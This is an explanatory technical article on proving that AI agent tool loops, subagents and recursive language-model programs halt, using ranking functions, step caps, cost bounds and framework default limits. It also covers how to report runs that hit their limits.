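# Proving that AI agents stop: ranking functions and size-change termination for tool loops and subagents

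## How an agent loop runs and what a proof that it halts requires

An AI agent is a program that lets a language model carry out a task over many steps. The model replies to a prompt, then an ordinary program (the scaffold) executes the actions specified in the reply and sends the results back to the model, which replies again. Coding assistants such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code work this way. Some agents also start other agents, called subagents, each with its own prompt. Every reply takes time and costs money, so people who run agents want to know that the loop will end, and preferably when.

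Since the 1940s, computer scientists have studied whether ordinary programs stop, a problem called termination. Two of their methods might also work for agents. A ranking function assigns each program state a value, such as a natural number, that falls at every step of a loop and cannot fall forever. Size-change termination applies a related idea to programs that call themselves. Both methods rely on the program's text, but an agent's next step also depends on a model's output, which can't be determined from the code. It is far from obvious how much of either method still applies.

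### The loop

Stripped of error handling, an agent fits in eight lines:

```
1  history = [instructions, tool_descriptions, user_request]
2  while true:
3      reply = model(history)
4      history.append(reply)
5      if reply.tool_calls is empty:
6          return reply.text
7      for call in reply.tool_calls:
8          history.append(execute(call))
```

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes these steps for Codex's command-line version. Line 1 builds the first prompt. Line 2 starts a loop that has no exit condition of its own. Line 3 sends the whole history to the model and waits for a reply, which may contain text, tool calls or both. A tool call is a request, in a fixed format, for the scaffold to do something such as run a shell command or search the web. Line 4 adds the reply to the history, because the next request has to contain everything that came before. The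 loop can end only at lines 5 and 6, where the scaffold gives the reply's text to the user and stops if the reply has no tool calls. Otherwise, lines 7 and 8 execute each call and append the result to the history, and the loop returns to line 3.

In an example from Anthropic's documentation for its agent toolkit, a user asks for a fix to some failing tests. The model's first reply contains a tool call for the scaffold to run the tests, and three fail. The second contains calls to read two files. The third contains calls to edit one of those files and rerun the tests, which pass. The fourth reports the fix in a sentence of text and contains no tool calls, so the loop ends.

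The scaffold makes no decisions. GitHub's *The agent loop*, the documentation for the Copilot command-line agent, describes the scaffold as "purely mechanical" and the model as the decision-maker for when to stop. Line 5 is ordinary code, but the model's output determines which branch it takes.

### Well-founded orders and ranking functions

A strict order < on a set W is well-founded if every non-empty subset of W has a minimal element, meaning one with no other element of the subset below it. Equivalently, W contains no infinite descending chain w₀ > w₁ > w₂ > … . The natural numbers are well-founded under their usual order; a descending chain from 7, for example, has at most seven steps. The integers are not, because −1, −2, −3, … descends forever, and neither are the positive fractions, because 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … descends forever without reaching zero. Showing that an error score shrinks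 at every step is therefore not enough to prove that a loop halts.

For the program itself, Gasarch (2011), in *Proving Programs Terminate using Well-Founded Orderings, Ramsey's Theorem, and Matrices*, uses a set S of states, a set I of possible starting states and a relation R, where R(s, t) holds if one pass of the loop can take the program from s to t. A ranking function is a map f from S to a well-founded order W such that

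R(s, t) implies f(t) < f(s).

To prove that this forces a halt, suppose some run never ended, with states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. Every step satisfies R, so f(s₀) > f(s₁) > f(s₂) > … would be an infinite descending chain in W. W has no such chain, so every run ends.

One of Gasarch's programs shows the method at work. Three whole numbers start at any values, and on every pass the user picks one of three updates:

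```
while x > 0 and y > 0 and z > 0:
    pick A:  (x, y, z) = (x+1, y-1, z-1)
      or B:  (x, y, z) = (x-1, y+1, z-1)
      or C:  (x, y, z) = (x-1, y-1, z+1)
```

The sum of the variables falls by exactly 1 on every pass, whichever update the user picks, even though no single variable falls every time. Suppose the loop starts at (2, 3, 2), with sum 7. Picking A gives (3, 2, 1), with sum 6. Then C gives (2, 1, 2), B gives (1, 2, 1), and A gives (2, 1, 0), where the loop stops because z has reached zero. That took four passes, within the maximum of seven set by the starting sum.

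Turing (1949), in *Checking a large routine*, presented the method in Cambridge at the inaugural conference of the EDSAC, an early computer. He proposed that the programmer help whoever checks a program by naming a quantity "asserted to decrease continually and vanish when the machine stops". Floyd (1967), in *Assigning Meanings to Programs*, made this a general technique. The prover attaches to every connection in a flowchart an expression with values in a well-ordered set, then shows that each command lowers the value. This proves that the whole program halts by checking one command at a time. Floyd credited the idea to Perlis and Gorn.

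### Two counters

A single number is sometimes not enough. Dijkstra (1982), in *On weak and strong termination*, gives a loop with two counters:

```
while x > 0 or y > 0:
    either (if x > 0):  x = x - 1;  y = any natural number
    or     (if y > 0):  y = y - 1
```

A run might go from (2, 1) to (2, 0), then to (1, 1000), then to (1, 999). The sum jumps from 2 to 1001, so it is not a ranking function. The pair is a ranking function under lexicographic order, the order of words in a dictionary, where (x′, y′) < (x, y) if x′ < x, or if x′ = x and y′ < y. For example, (1, 1000) is below (2, 0) because 1 < 2. The order is well-founded because the first component can fall only finitely often, and the second can fall only finitely often while the first stays the same. Filliâtre's *An example from EWD 673* gives a version of the loop for the verification tool Why3, with this pair as the decreasing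 quantity.

Turing already used a lexicographic ranking in his own example, a routine that computes a factorial by repeated addition. An outer counter r climbs to n, and an inner counter s climbs to r. Leroy (2021), in *How can we reason about software?*, reproduces the page on which Turing ranks the routine's states by the ordinal (n − r)ω² + (r − s)ω + k, where k marks the position in the program. Ordinals extend counting past the finite numbers, and ω is the first ordinal above all of them. Ranking states this way amounts to ordering the triples (n − r, r − s, k) lexicographically.

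Turing also offered a "less highbrow" integer, 2⁸⁰(n − r) + 2⁴⁰(r − s) + k. When the outer counter advances, the first term falls by 2⁸⁰, the second rises by 2⁴⁰ and k goes from 1 to 5, so the total still falls. Turing remarked that the decreasing quantity can also be made an upper limit on the remaining running time. The integer works because the inner counter can increase only by a limited amount. In Dijkstra's loop, y can jump to any number, so no weight on x is large enough to offset every possible jump.

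### Why the halting problem does not forbid such proofs

Turing is better known for proving that no program can decide correctly, for every program and input, whether that program halts. If such a decider existed, one could write a program that runs the decider on itself and then does the opposite of its answer, so the decider would be wrong about that program. This result rules out only a single procedure that works for every program and input, so it is still possible to prove that particular programs halt.

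Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko (2011), in *Proving Program Termination*, restate the task so that a tool may answer "unknown" but may never answer wrongly. The work then lies in making "unknown" rare, and there has been a lot of progress on that. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, have a language model propose ranking functions for C programs and a symbolic verifier check them. The system proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, and 346 in combination with an existing tool. These were benchmark programs already known to halt, and the method covers single loops, so the figure says little about large software. One of their examples is

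```
while x > 0:
    x = x - y
    y = y + 1
```

Starting from x = 5 and y = −2, x takes the values 5, 7, 8, 8, 7, 5, 2, −2. The loop's exit depends on x, which rises before it falls. Li and colleagues show that no expression of the form ax + by + c can rank the loop, but a lexicographic pair can. The first component of the pair is 1 − y while y is zero or negative, and 0 afterwards; the second is x. On this run the pair takes the values (3, 5), (2, 7), (1, 8), (0, 8), (0, 7), (0, 5), (0, 2), and then the loop exits.

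According to Gasarch, the theorem about ranking functions also holds in reverse. If every run of a program is finite, the program has a ranking function, though perhaps a contrived one. The halting problem therefore makes ranking functions hard to find in general but doesn't prevent them from existing.

Floyd recognised a limit on guaranteeing that programs halt. A program that searches for a proof of a given formula may run forever when there is none, and no one can guarantee that it halts "without a fundamental loss of power". Some agent tasks are similar. An agent looking for the cause of a bug does not know beforehand how long the search will take, and any rule that is sure to stop it will sometimes stop it too early. Whoever writes the scaffold can accept those early stops and, unlike someone handed an arbitrary program to analyse, can choose a program that is easy to prove halts.

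### The model's reply as the worst case

The difficulty with agents comes from line 3 of the loop. Under Gasarch's convention, a program that takes input terminates only if no user, however malicious, can keep it running. Treating the model as that user gives demonic nondeterminism, which means assuming the worst possible reply wherever the code leaves the reply open. In the lecture slides *Abstract Interpretation*, Urban (2025) says a program has definite termination if every execution is finite, and potential termination if at least one is. Practically every agent loop has potential termination because the model could always answer in plain text, but a guarantee that the loop halts requires definite termination.

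In the eight-line loop, the state at the top of the loop is the history h. R(h, h′) holds whenever h′ is h plus a possible reply with tool calls and the results of those calls. A ranking function would have to decrease from h to every such h′. But the code allows the model to request the same test run every time, which produces an endless sequence of histories h₀, h₁, h₂, …, so no ranking function exists.

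A proof that the loop halts cannot assume that the model eventually reports that it is done. Ranking each state by the number of tool calls left before that report makes the same assumption, because the number is undefined if the run never ends. The number of open items on a to-do list does not work as a ranking function either if the model maintains the list. Codex, for example, gives its model a tool for updating a plan, and the model can add items as well as complete them, so the count need not decrease.

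The room left in the context window, the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) that a model can handle in one call, can increase while Codex runs, so it is not a valid ranking function. The history grows on every pass, which shrinks the room. But when the history passes a threshold, Bolin explains, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter list of items that stands for the conversation so far, and the agent carries on. The room would be a valid ranking function if the scaffold instead quit when the window was full.

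*When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an example of the bare pattern in the open-source project Bisheng. A function calls a model repeatedly as long as the model's reported finish reason is a tool call. Each pass adds a web-search request and its result message to the history. The code contains a `break`, but it exits only an inner loop over the tool calls. The outer loop can exit, but Hou and colleagues write that this exit "is controlled by model output and is not a deterministic bound".

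As GitHub describes Copilot's autopilot mode, a plain-text reply does not always end the loop at line 6. If the model stops requesting tools without having called a special tool that marks the task as complete, the scaffold inserts a message telling it to keep working, and the loop starts again. This probably gets more tasks finished, but a proof of halting must then account for a second point where the model's output determines whether the loop continues.

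A worst-case, or demonic, analysis assumes that the model may always make whatever choice keeps the loop running. This ignores what is known about models' behaviour, including that they usually stop. However, it requires no estimate of how likely they are to stop, and the proof still holds if the model changes. Probabilistic ranking arguments do use such estimates, and require only that a quantity fall on average. They are only as reliable as their probabilities, which may shift with a new model version or an unusual document in the history.

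The proof needs a quantity that the scaffold's code lowers on every pass, whatever the model replies. The simplest is a step cap, a counter that the model cannot change. This proves that the loop makes finitely many passes, but not that each pass finishes. Each oracle call, meaning each call to the model or a tool that the analysis treats as a black box, must also return. A shell command that hangs will stall an agent even if its counter works correctly. The shell tool that Bolin prints accepts a timeout, but only as an optional argument that the model fills in, so a proof would need the scaffold to set its own limit.

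### Halting, a known bound and an acceptable cost

"The agent always stops" can mean several things of quite different strength. Consider a loop that asks the model once how long it should be:

```
n = model("How many sources should be read?")   # any natural number
while n > 0:
    read_next_source()
    n = n - 1
```

Suppose that the scaffold accepts any natural number and that reading a source always returns. The loop then halts, because only the code changes n after the model's answer. But nobody can give a limit on the number of passes before the answer arrives, because if someone proposes 1000, the model may output 1001.

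After the model answers, the ranking function gives each state the rank n, which falls by 1 on each pass. The state before the answer needs a rank above every n that could follow. No natural number is large enough, so the rank starts at the ordinal ω, which is greater than all of them. It drops to some finite n when the model answers and counts down from there. Urban and Miné (2014), in *An Abstract Domain to Infer Ordinal-Valued Ranking Functions*, derive such ranks by working backwards from the final states, which get 0. Every earlier state gets a value just above those of all its successors. If the successors' values have no finite bound, that value is an infinite ordinal.

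Dijkstra calls termination weak if a program cannot run forever but may have no upper limit on its running time, and strong if it is certain to stop within some fixed time. The two differ only when a single step can have infinitely many outcomes. If all possible runs are drawn as a tree in which every point has finitely many branches and no path is infinite, the whole tree is finite, and the length of its longest path limits how many steps any run can take. *The equivalence of bounded nondeterminacy and continuity* (Dijkstra, 1982) relates this condition on outcomes to continuity, a basic mathematical property of programs.

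A model cannot actually reply with "any natural number", because a reply consists of tokens from a fixed vocabulary and the context window limits how many. There are therefore finitely many possible replies, and the number of passes is bounded. The bound is too large to help in practice, since a twenty-digit reply can set the number of passes to almost 10²⁰, which would take about three trillion years at one pass per second. An exercise solution from the University of Toronto quotes a textbook's claim that specifying termination "without a practical time bound is worthless", because nobody can ever observe a program failing to halt. That seems too harsh for agents. The proof with ω is useful because it traces the problem to a single number, the model's answer. One line of code in the scaffold can cap that number at 50, which turns a weak guarantee into a strong one.

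Limiting the number of passes does not by itself limit cost, because later passes tend to cost more than earlier ones. If the first prompt has p tokens and every pass adds a more, then n passes send np + an(n − 1)/2 tokens to the model. With illustrative values of p = 10,000 and a = 2,000, 50 passes send about 3 million tokens and 100 passes send about 11 million. Bolin concedes that the data Codex sends over a conversation grows quadratically. Reusing earlier computation (prompt caching) can reduce the growth in the work of running the model to linear, but only when each prompt begins with an exact copy of the last. Bounding the bill therefore requires a limit on the number of passes and a limit on the cost of each pass, including whatever its tools and subagents spend. A ranking function cannot determine whether the resulting figure is acceptable, because that depends on who is paying and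 for what.

A proof that the loop halts doesn't show that the agent did its job. In Anthropic's example of the failing tests, a limit of two turns would have ended the run before the edit. The termination proof would still hold, but the tests would still be broken. The toolkit reports such an ending as an error rather than a success. Codex's loop also ends when the model outputs a question for the user. GitHub therefore keeps two signals. One fires whenever the loop has ended, and the other fires only if the model has marked the task complete, which relies on the model's own assessment of its work.

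## Tool loops with a step counter

A step cap gives the eight-line agent loop the decreasing quantity it otherwise lacks. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, develops this idea in a small formal language for describing agents. λ_A extends the lambda calculus, a minimal notation in which programs consist only of functions and their arguments. Every term in λ_A has a type, such as "text" or "function from text to text", and terms can be combined only if their types fit. Liu's additions include terms for calling a model and calling an external tool, and a loop with a built-in limit, written fixₙ.

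Developers often describe an agent in a configuration file. One of Liu's examples is a coding assistant whose file has the line `maxSteps: 20` and a tool called `terminate`, which the model calls when it has finished. Liu's compiler turns such a file into a fix₂₀ term. The loop body gets an action from the model, runs the matching tool and repeats, a pattern called a ReAct loop. Liu also built a configuration checker based on the calculus and ran it on 835 files from GitHub.

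### The counter as a ranking function

Two rules define the bounded loop. In Liu's notation, with e for the loop's body and v for its input, they are

fix₀ e v → v

fixₙ e v → v′, whenever n > 0 and e (λx. fixₙ₋₁ e x) v → v′.

The same rules in Python:

```
def fix(n, body, v):
    if n == 0:
        return v
    again = lambda x: fix(n - 1, body, x)
    return body(again, v)
```

The first rule returns the input unchanged when the counter has reached zero. The second runs the body once, which counts as one unfolding, and passes it a function `again` that the body may call to repeat the loop. This function has n − 1 already fixed inside it, and the body never receives n itself, so nothing the model writes can raise the counter.

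Suppose the agent with the failing tests starts with n = 2. On the first unfolding, the model requests a test run, the scaffold appends the results, and the body calls `again`. The counter is now 1. On the second unfolding, the model requests the contents of two source files, the scaffold appends them, and the body calls `again`. The counter is now 0, so the first rule returns the history unchanged, ending with the contents of those files.

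Liu proves by induction on n that fixₙ stops after at most n unfoldings. When n = 0, the first rule applies and there are no unfoldings. For larger n, suppose the claim holds for n − 1. The loop unfolds once, the body calls `again` at most once, and that call takes at most n − 1 further unfoldings, for a total of at most n. Liu covers only the case where the model gives one fixed reply to each prompt, but the induction doesn't use this restriction. The proof works for any reply, including the worst one, so it also holds under demonic nondeterminism.

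The counter n falls only once per pass. Liu splits a pass into seven phases: calling the model, parsing the reply, choosing the tool, running it, formatting the result, updating memory and checking whether to stop. To rank these phases too, we can pair n with the number of phases left, much as Turing added a term for the position in his program. The pair falls lexicographically at each phase, from (20, 7) to (20, 6) and eventually from (20, 1) to (19, 7).

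Two of those phases, the model call and the tool run, wait for something outside the scaffold. The theorem explicitly assumes that each of these oracle calls returns. Liu concedes that timeouts and rate limits may break this assumption in real services. If the scaffold abandons every call after 60 seconds and each pass makes two calls, it waits at most 40 minutes over 20 passes. Retries also need a limit, because each one adds a call to the same pass.

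Liu checked the theory in Coq, a proof assistant (a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms). The development has 1,519 lines and 42 theorems, with no step left unproved. It represents model and tool calls as functions that always return a value, so the condition on oracle calls is an axiom. Coq can check what follows from that assumption, but not whether a shell command will hang. Liu lists the termination of the bounded loop among the checked results, but not the theorem about cost.

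### A body that calls itself twice

The induction relies on the body calling `again` at most once per unfolding. If λ_A's typing rule enforced this, the point would need no further attention. The rule requires the body to have the type

(τ → τ) → (τ → τ),

where τ is any type. In words, the body takes a function from τ to τ, namely `again`, and returns another function from τ to τ. For an agent, τ is usually text.

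Now consider an agent that writes a draft by calling itself and then calls itself again to revise the draft:

```
def body(again, x):
    y = model(x)
    draft = again(y)
    return again(draft)
```

The model takes text and returns text, so y is text. Since `again` also takes text and returns text, the whole body does too, and the typing rule accepts it.

Each self-call gets its own copy of n − 1. If U(n) is the number of unfoldings, then U(0) = 0 and U(n) = 1 + 2U(n − 1), so U(n) = 2ⁿ − 1. For n = 20, there are 1,048,575 unfoldings, each with one model call. At $0.01 per call, the run costs about $10,486, whereas the theorem predicts 20 calls and a cost of $0.20. At two seconds per call, roughly Liu's baseline latency, the run would take 24 days. With three self-calls per unfolding, the count is (3²⁰ − 1)/2, or about 1.7 billion.

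The agent still halts, because the counter falls with each nested call, so no chain of calls is longer than n, and each call starts only two more. The counter limits only the depth of nesting, and the error is to treat it as a limit on total work. If all the calls shared one counter instead of each getting a copy, the total would be limited to n again.

The formal statement in the Coq proof presumably either restricts the body or counts only the depth, because Coq should reject the claim that every well-typed body gives at most n unfoldings. Liu does not say which, and promises to release the Coq files only when the paper is formally published.

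Most agents are unaffected, because Liu's translation of an ordinary tool loop has one branch per tool, and each branch either runs its tool and calls `again` once or returns without calling it. The theorem is correct for loops of that form. A stricter type system could enforce the condition by tracking how many times a function uses its argument. Liu mentions a version of this, graded types, as a possible extension for predicting cost.

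### How many calls fit in a step

Liu's cost theorem says that a run of fixₙ costs at most n times the dearest single oracle call:

cost ≤ n × max cᵢ,

where cᵢ is the price of call i. With 20 steps at $0.01 each, that gives $0.20, and Liu recommends the figure for estimating costs before deployment.

According to the proof, each unfolding makes at most one oracle call, but the same sentence describes the body as calling the model and then selecting a tool. The theorem's definition of an oracle call covers both, so a step can make two calls, and the bound for such a loop should be n times the sum of the two prices. The $0.20 figure holds if the tools are free, as reading a local file is, but not if the tool is a paid model or search service.

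In Liu's comparison of predicted and actual calls, the predictions for agents do allow two calls per step. A research agent with n = 20 made 15 calls out of a predicted maximum of 40, an agent that rewrites its own prompt made 8 out of 20, and one that refines a text made 3 out of 10. Two factorial programs, which call the model once per step, made exactly the 4 and 6 calls predicted. Liu then gives the guaranteed maximum cost of a run as $0.40, double the earlier figure.

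No run exceeded its prediction, but all three agents stopped early on their own, so the runs did not test the limit. A harder test would remove the `terminate` tool and count what happens over all 20 steps.

Two calls per step may also be too few. A model can request several tools in one reply, and the scaffold runs them all before the next pass. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?* on LangChain's user forum, nirgi reported a successful run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls. With n = 17, the theorem as stated allows 17 calls and the two-call version allows 34, but the agent made 77.

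A correct bound needs a second number, k, the most tool calls that the scaffold will run from one reply. The cost is then at most n(c_model + k·c_tool). If the code doesn't enforce k, the model's output determines how many tool calls run, and the step cap alone does not bound the tool cost. A limit on concurrent tool calls does not supply k, because the remaining calls still run later. LangChain offers a separate limit on the total number of tool calls in a run, which bounds them more directly.

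### The price of resending the history

The theorem assumes that each call uses a known, constant number of tokens, but each model call in a tool loop resends a longer history than the last. If the first prompt has p tokens and every step adds t more, the prompts for n calls contain np + tn(n − 1)/2 tokens in total, which is the quadratic total given earlier.

With p = 2,000, t = 1,500 and n = 20, the first term is 40,000 and the second is 1,500 × 190 = 285,000, so the run sends 325,000 input tokens. Multiplying the first call's input tokens by 20 would give an estimate of 40,000, about an eighth of the total.

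Liu's inequality holds if the maximum is taken over the whole run. The last call is the largest, at 30,500 tokens, and 20 × 30,500 = 610,000, which is above 325,000. But knowing the size of the last call before deployment requires a limit on t, which the scaffold mostly can't control. It depends on how much the model writes and on the length of the tool results, which varies with the file or web page the tool opens.

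The scaffold can limit t. *Loop Control*, in the documentation for the TypeScript toolkit AI SDK, shows a setting that caps the output of each model call and a hook that shortens long tool results before the next call. If a reply can have at most m tokens, and the scaffold runs at most k tools from it and cuts each result to r tokens, then t is at most m + kr and the formula gives a real bound. The scaffold can also trim the history. An example in *Running agents*, in the documentation for OpenAI's agent-building toolkit, Agents SDK, keeps only the last five items. If each item has a maximum length, prompt size is bounded and the total grows only in proportion to n. The agent can no longer see older items, however, so it may need extra steps.

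Even without these measures, the context window limits each call. Twenty calls to a model with a 200,000-token window can send at most 4 million tokens. This bound holds for any t, but it is twelve times the estimate above.

A stop condition can also count money directly. An example from AI SDK adds up the tokens used so far, prices them at $0.01 per thousand for input and $0.03 per thousand for output, and ends the loop once the total passes $0.50. At those prices, the 325,000 input tokens would cost $3.25. With the same p and t, input alone would cost $0.455 after seven calls and $0.58 after eight, so the loop would stop after the eighth. It overshoots the limit because it checks the total only after each call. A very large tool result could make the overshoot much larger, so a strict budget has to reserve the price of the next call before making it.

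Money left can serve as a ranking function only if every pass is sure to reduce it by some minimum amount. The example code treats a missing usage figure as zero. If the model provider stopped reporting usage, the recorded total would stay at zero while the real bill grew, and the budget condition would never stop the loop. A step counter doesn't depend on usage reports, so it is worth keeping one alongside the budget. AI SDK lets a developer list several conditions and stops the loop when any of them holds.

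### Default limits in current frameworks

Most developers don't write their own loop, so n is often a framework's default. OpenAI's Agents SDK counts turns, each consisting of one model call and the tools it requests. The default is 10, as OpenAI confirmed in the release notes for version 0.10.0 of the JavaScript edition. AI SDK counts steps in much the same way, and its `ToolLoopAgent` has a default of 20.

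LangGraph, LangChain's agent framework, represents an agent as a graph and counts super-steps, which are ticks of the scheduler that moves through the graph. The default limit is 25, according to LangChain. According to a reply to nirgi, each model call takes one super-step, and each round of tools takes another, however many tools run in parallel. With one more for entering the graph, N model calls use 2N super-steps, so the default allows 12 calls. Some add-ons, such as hooks, also take super-steps, so an agent with one hook that runs before every model call and another that runs after it gets only 6 calls.

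The last column below applies the formula with p = 2,000 and t = 1,500.

| Framework | Default | Model calls allowed | At the limit | Input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 10 turns | 10 | raises an error | 87,500 |
| LangGraph | 25 super-steps | 12 in a plain agent | raises an error | 123,000 |
| AI SDK, `ToolLoopAgent` | 20 steps | 20 | stops and logs a warning | 325,000 |
| AI SDK, `WorkflowAgent` | none | no limit | does not apply | no limit |

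CrewAI, a framework for teams of agents with assigned roles, is harder to classify because, as Liu reports, it detects completion in its own Python code, outside the configuration file. Liu's checker warned that a CrewAI file for a research analyst specified no maximum number of steps. Anyone trying to prove that this agent halts would have to find the counter in the framework's code.

A developer can remove the cap with one line. OpenAI's toolkit accepts `null` as the maximum number of turns, and AI SDK has a condition called `isLoopFinished()` that never triggers. Custom conditions in AI SDK can also remove the cap, though less visibly, because they replace the default. One of its examples stops the loop when the model writes "ANSWER:". If that is the only condition, stopping again depends entirely on model output.

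Raising the limit preserves the proof that the agent stops, but the proof may then be of little use. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* notes that reaching the limit often means an infinite loop, but that complex graphs can reach it legitimately. It suggests passing a higher limit and gives 1,000 as an example, which allows 500 model calls in a plain agent. On the assumptions above, those calls would send about 188 million input tokens, costing $1,881 at the example price.

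The limit a developer sets may also differ from the one the program uses. In *Increasing recursion limit on deployment*, rkauf set a limit of 100 that worked on a local machine, but the deployed agent still stopped at 25. The limit used can also be higher than the one set. LangChain's *RECURSION_LIMIT_FLOOR* describes a setting that rejects any value under 25 and uses another configured value or the default instead, so someone who asked for 10 steps would get at least 25. A halting proof should therefore use the value that the running loop reads.

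### Unfinished runs that look finished

When the counter runs out, the scaffold has to return something, and in λ_A it returns the current state. Liu models the `terminate` tool as the identity function, which returns its input unchanged, and fix₀ does the same. A run in which the model declared the task complete therefore ends in the same operation as a run that ran out of steps, and the caller gets text in both cases. Liu also proves type safety, which guarantees that the result has the right type but not that it is an answer.

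In the informal overview early in Liu's paper, fix₀ reduces to an error, but under the formal rule it returns the input. The halting proof works with either version.

The difference is large for the caller. In the two-step run above, the returned text ends with the contents of two source files, and the tests still fail. If the next program expects a description of a fix, it will treat this text as one. Liu's calculus lets developers chain agents so that each one's output becomes the next one's input, and a chain would pass the unfinished text along. A research agent that ran out of steps halfway through its sources would pass half the evidence to a writing agent, which could turn it into a confident summary. Nobody reading that summary could tell that the research agent had hit the cap. An error stops the chain where the problem arose, and a developer who wants the partial result can still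 catch the error and ask for it. If the program instead returns the text and discards the reason for stopping, the caller can't recover that reason.

The OpenAI toolkit and LangGraph both raise errors by default when a loop reaches its limit. OpenAI's developer guide groups turn limits with failures, separately from expected pauses such as waiting for a person's approval. AI SDK is closer to λ_A. It logs a warning if its default limit ends a loop that could have continued, but not if a developer set the same limit explicitly. In its example of a hand-written loop, the loop ends after ten passes, and the code that follows has to compare the counter with the maximum to determine why the loop ended.

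However, returning only an error can lose useful work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user complained that they couldn't retrieve the agent's output or the last tool result after hitting the limit, although some of the work they had paid for seemed complete. OpenAI's toolkit now lets a developer supply a handler that returns a chosen output instead of the error. The documented example returns a sentence saying that the agent couldn't finish within the turn limit. A person would understand it, but a program that reads only the final output would still need a separate flag.

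The same trade-off appears in the advice to nirgi. One suggestion is a hook that ends the run after 30 seconds with an ordinary message, so that downstream programs "still see a completed run". The reply presents this as an advantage, but it keeps those programs from knowing that the time limit cut the run off, which is what they most need to know. The hook also runs only before model calls, so it can't interrupt a tool that hangs.

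A better result would pair the text with a label, either "finished" or "out of steps". λ_A already has labelled values, and its typing rules require any program that branches on them to handle every label. The next agent in a chain could then use the partial work but could not mistake it for a finished answer.

LangGraph can also save its state as it goes, which lets a developer catch the error and resume the run with a new allowance of steps. The halting proof covers each run separately. If the code resumes automatically every time it hits the limit, the outer loop has no ranking function and the agent may never stop. Even a fixed number of resumptions uses more tokens than the same number of calls in separate runs, because the history carries over. With the figures above, three separate runs of 20 calls would send 975,000 input tokens, but one run resumed twice would make 60 calls on a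 single growing history and send 2,775,000.

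## Recursive calls on ever smaller pieces of a text

A step counter makes a loop halt by counting down a number unrelated to the task, but some tasks already involve a quantity that decreases. If a program reads a long document by cutting it into pieces and processing each piece the same way, the pieces get shorter at each level of recursion. Their length is a natural number, so it can serve as the ranking function, provided that ordinary code decides where to cut.

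*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes such a program, λ-RLM. It modifies an earlier design, the Recursive Language Model (RLM), in which the model writes the code that cuts the text into pieces.

### Recursion that the model writes

An RLM answers questions about texts too long for a model's context window. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, store the text as a variable in a Python session instead of putting it in the prompt. The model gets only a description of the variable, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code to inspect the text, and that code may call a model on any part of it:

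```
session = start_python(context=text, ask=submodel)
history = [describe(session)]
while true:
    code = model(history)
    output = run(code, session)
    history.append(code, shorten(output))
    if session.Final is set:
        return session.Final
```

For instance, the model might count how many of 5,000 questions ask about a place by writing a loop that passes 100 questions at a time to `ask`, adds up the answers and stores the total in `Final`. Running as an RLM raised GPT-5's score from 0.1 to 58.0 on OOLONG-Pairs, a test that requires comparing nearly all pairs of entries in a text.

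The loop ends only when the model's code sets `Final`. The model may instead write `print(len(context))` on every pass, so the loop can run forever and, like the eight-line agent loop, has no ranking function. Roy and colleagues reach the same conclusion because the generated code may not reduce the input, but that reason rules out only input length as the ranking function.

A context window of K tokens limits the loop to at most K turns, assuming that each turn adds at least one token and that the scaffold quits when the window is full. Zhang and colleagues, who suggest this kind of limit, put it at K/c turns if the scaffold trims each turn to c tokens, but turns shorter than c leave room for more. Even a limit on turns doesn't make the program halt, because a single turn can contain `while True: ask(context)`. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical treatment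 of models that call themselves, defines the result only for runs that return, and its experiments use a finite iteration budget.

Working versions of RLM rely on counters. According to *DISCO* (2026), the official settings allow 30 turns and a recursion depth of 1, so the model's code can call a plain model, but that model can't run code or make further calls. Neither setting limits the number of calls within a turn, and *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) notes that the reference implementation "has no notion of a model-call budget". Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder made thousands of calls for basic tasks until they added a warning to its prompt, but a worst-case proof can't rely on such a warning.

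DSPy, a framework for programming with language models, adds the missing counter in its version. According to DSPy's *RLM*, a run gets 20 turns and 50 sub-calls by default, and each prompt in a batch counts as one sub-call. If the turns run out, one more call extracts an answer from the history, for a maximum of 71 model calls, excluding retries. The documentation lists no limit on how long a block of code may run, so a halting proof would also need a timeout or a check of the code before it runs.

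### Recursion that the scaffold controls

λ-RLM keeps the text in a variable but takes the control flow away from the model. At its centre is a short recursive function:

```
def solve(text):
    if len(text) <= threshold:
        return model(text)
    pieces  = split(text, k)
    results = map(solve, pieces)
    return reduce(combine, results)
```

`split` cuts the text into k pieces, `map` applies `solve` to each piece, and `reduce` merges the results. All three are ordinary code, fixed before the run. The model reads the pieces at or below the threshold, which are the leaves of the recursion tree. It also makes one choice at the start, when it looks at a short preview and picks one of six task types, such as "search" or "aggregate". Code then looks up the matching plan and sets the threshold, k and the merging rule. Roy and colleagues express the recursion with a fixed-point operator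 much like Liu's fixₙ, but without a counter, because the length of the text serves the same purpose.

With |P| for the length of a text P and τ for the threshold, the rank is

r(P) = ⌈log_k(|P|/τ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. This is the number of times the program must cut the text to bring every piece down to the threshold.

The proof that `solve` halts is by induction on the rank. It assumes that the model returns on every input that fits in its context window (A1) and that every other operator is deterministic and always returns (A2). At rank 0, the text is at or below the threshold, so `solve` makes one model call, which returns by A1. At a higher rank r, the text has at most τkʳ tokens, so an even split gives pieces of at most τkʳ⁻¹ tokens. Each piece therefore has rank at most r − 1, and `solve` halts on it by the induction hypothesis. Splitting and merging return by A2,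 so `solve` halts on the whole text.

Take a text of 1,000,000 tokens with τ = 32,000 and k = 2. Then log₂(31.25) is about 4.97, which rounds up to 5:

| Cuts so far | Pieces | Tokens in each | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 500,000 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 250,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 125,000 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 62,500 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31,250 | 0 |

The program makes 33 calls: one to detect the task type and 32 leaf calls. Even if every reply is nonsense, it still makes 33 calls and stops. The leaf calls together process each token of the text once, plus a copy of the instructions for each piece, so input grows roughly in proportion to the text, unlike in a tool loop that resends its history.

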